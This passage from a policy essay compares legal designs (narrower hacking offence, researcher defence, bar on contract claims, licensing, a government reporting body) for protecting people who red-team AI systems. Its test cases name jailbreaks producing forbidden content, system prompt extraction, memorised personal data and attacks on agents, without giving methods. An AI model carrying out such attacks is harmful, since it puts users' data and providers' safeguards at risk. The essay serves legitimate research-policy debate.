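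A carelessly worded statute might even excuse AI companies for accidents like these. OpenAI was testing its models to make them safer. It probably wouldn't qualify for protection under Rapid7's draft, because it wasn't looking for flaws in Hugging Face's computers, but it would have a better argument if Congress protected "AI safety research" in general terms. People who want the law to cover safety as well as security need to make clear that it protects testing the target system, not damaging someone else's.

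### Five designs for a statute

Congress could change what counts as hacking, give researchers a defence, stop companies from enforcing certain terms, license researchers, or protect people who report flaws. The table shows whether each of the first four options would help in each case, considering only the claims that the option addresses. In every case, the fifth option, a reporting body, would protect the report but not the test.

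| | Narrower offence | Defence to hacking suits | Bar on contract claims | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: forbidden content | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Case 2: system prompt | Probably | Yes, if unpublished | Yes | Yes |
| Case 3: memorised personal data | Probably | Yes, within limits | Yes | Yes |
| Case 3: another user's data | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Case 4: own test account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
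| Case 4: stranger's account | No | No | No | No |
| Case 5: return after a ban | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | No |

EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) argues that Congress should limit the CFAA to people who break into computers, and regards a 2013 bill called Aaron's Law as a good start. The bill was named after Aaron Swartz, a programmer who died that year while facing CFAA charges for downloading academic articles. Under the bill, the offence would have required circumventing a technical or physical measure designed to keep unauthorised people from the information. EFF blames the bill's failure partly on the Justice Department and large technology companies.

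The main advantage of this design is that nobody has to prove good faith. It would protect security testers, researchers who study bias, and students who reword a blocked question. It would also protect a customer with bad intentions from a hacking charge, but the government could still prosecute that person for any crime they committed with the answer. For AI, Congress would have to add that a safety filter does not count as a barrier under the narrower offence. Otherwise a company could argue that the offence still covers jailbreaks.

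An affirmative defence like Rapid7's would help in some cases where the researcher has actually entered a closed area. Rapid7 thinks private lawsuits are a much more common threat to researchers than federal prosecution, so its draft does not change the criminal offence. The defence applies only when the company relies on economic loss of at least $5,000. A suit could still go ahead if, for example, the test had threatened medical care or public safety.

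That exception could defeat the defence in Case 1 if the forbidden content were instructions for a weapon, because the company might argue that the jailbreak threatened public safety. Rapid7's definition of a vulnerability, taken from a 2015 statute, is also a problem. It covers something that could help a person defeat a "security control", and the statute defines such controls as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information systems. A filter that keeps a model from explaining how to make explosives arguably protects none of these. To cover such filters, Congress would need to mention safety controls explicitly.

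Researchers also can't raise the defence until they are sued, and they then have to prove every condition. Those who can't afford a lawyer may settle anyway.

Congress could bar contract claims by making terms unenforceable to the extent that they forbid good-faith testing. This would address the risk that researchers in Park and Thomas's study mentioned most. The nearest existing proposal is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill with a safe harbor for research on social media. Klyman and colleagues think the bill probably excludes AI platforms and want Congress to include them.

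A statutory right to test AI systems would not stop companies from banning researchers' accounts unless it also forbade retaliation. Companies would object that they can't tell a researcher from an attacker during a test. They would more easily accept a legal duty to hear appeals, through a process like the one in the 2024 safe-harbor proposal, than a ban on suspensions.

Licensing would answer the companies' objection more directly. An independent body could approve researchers in advance, and companies would have to give those researchers access and keep their accounts open. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, which also published the proposal by Klyman and colleagues, published a proposal for a clearinghouse that would accredit AI evaluators and assign them to audits. Licensed researchers could safely do work that no statute should allow everyone to do, such as measuring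 how much personal data a model has memorised.

But a licence protects only the people who hold one. Britain's reported plan would have covered about 300 people. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues already saw "legal haves and have-nots" in the way companies favoured academics over independent researchers, and licensing could make that division official. Licensing would work better alongside a general protection than in place of one.

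The most modest reform would be a government body that receives reports. Under Rapid7's draft, reporting a flaw to CISA counts as telling the owner but not as making the flaw public. Pisaniello and colleagues similarly suggest that governments consider acting as intermediaries when researchers need protection. This could persuade people to report flaws they have stockpiled, particularly if the body accepted anonymous reports and could not pass names to prosecutors. CISA's current form would need changes because it has at least 18 required fields and covers only security incidents.

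Such a body could also help with content that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children. If a test unexpectedly produces this content, the researcher may commit a further crime by attaching it to a report. Only one of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI comparison gave any guidance on this.

The most useful combination for most AI testers would be a narrower offence and a bar on contract claims. Together they would cover Case 1, probably Case 2, and tests on the researcher's own agent, without requiring a judge to assess the researcher's motives. Case 3 needs a defence with strict limits on data. None of the designs should protect someone who attacks a stranger's agent.

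Congress would also have to deal with state law. A defence written only into the CFAA would leave a company free to sue under California's anti-hacking law, and other plaintiffs can sue without an anti-hacking law. After a ransomware gang attacked Columbus, Ohio, the city sued a security researcher who had examined the stolen data. Rapid7's defence would not have stopped any of the city's claims, which Disclose.io's list *Research Threats* gives as damages for criminal acts, invasion of privacy, negligence and civil conversion (wrongfully taking or using someone else's property).
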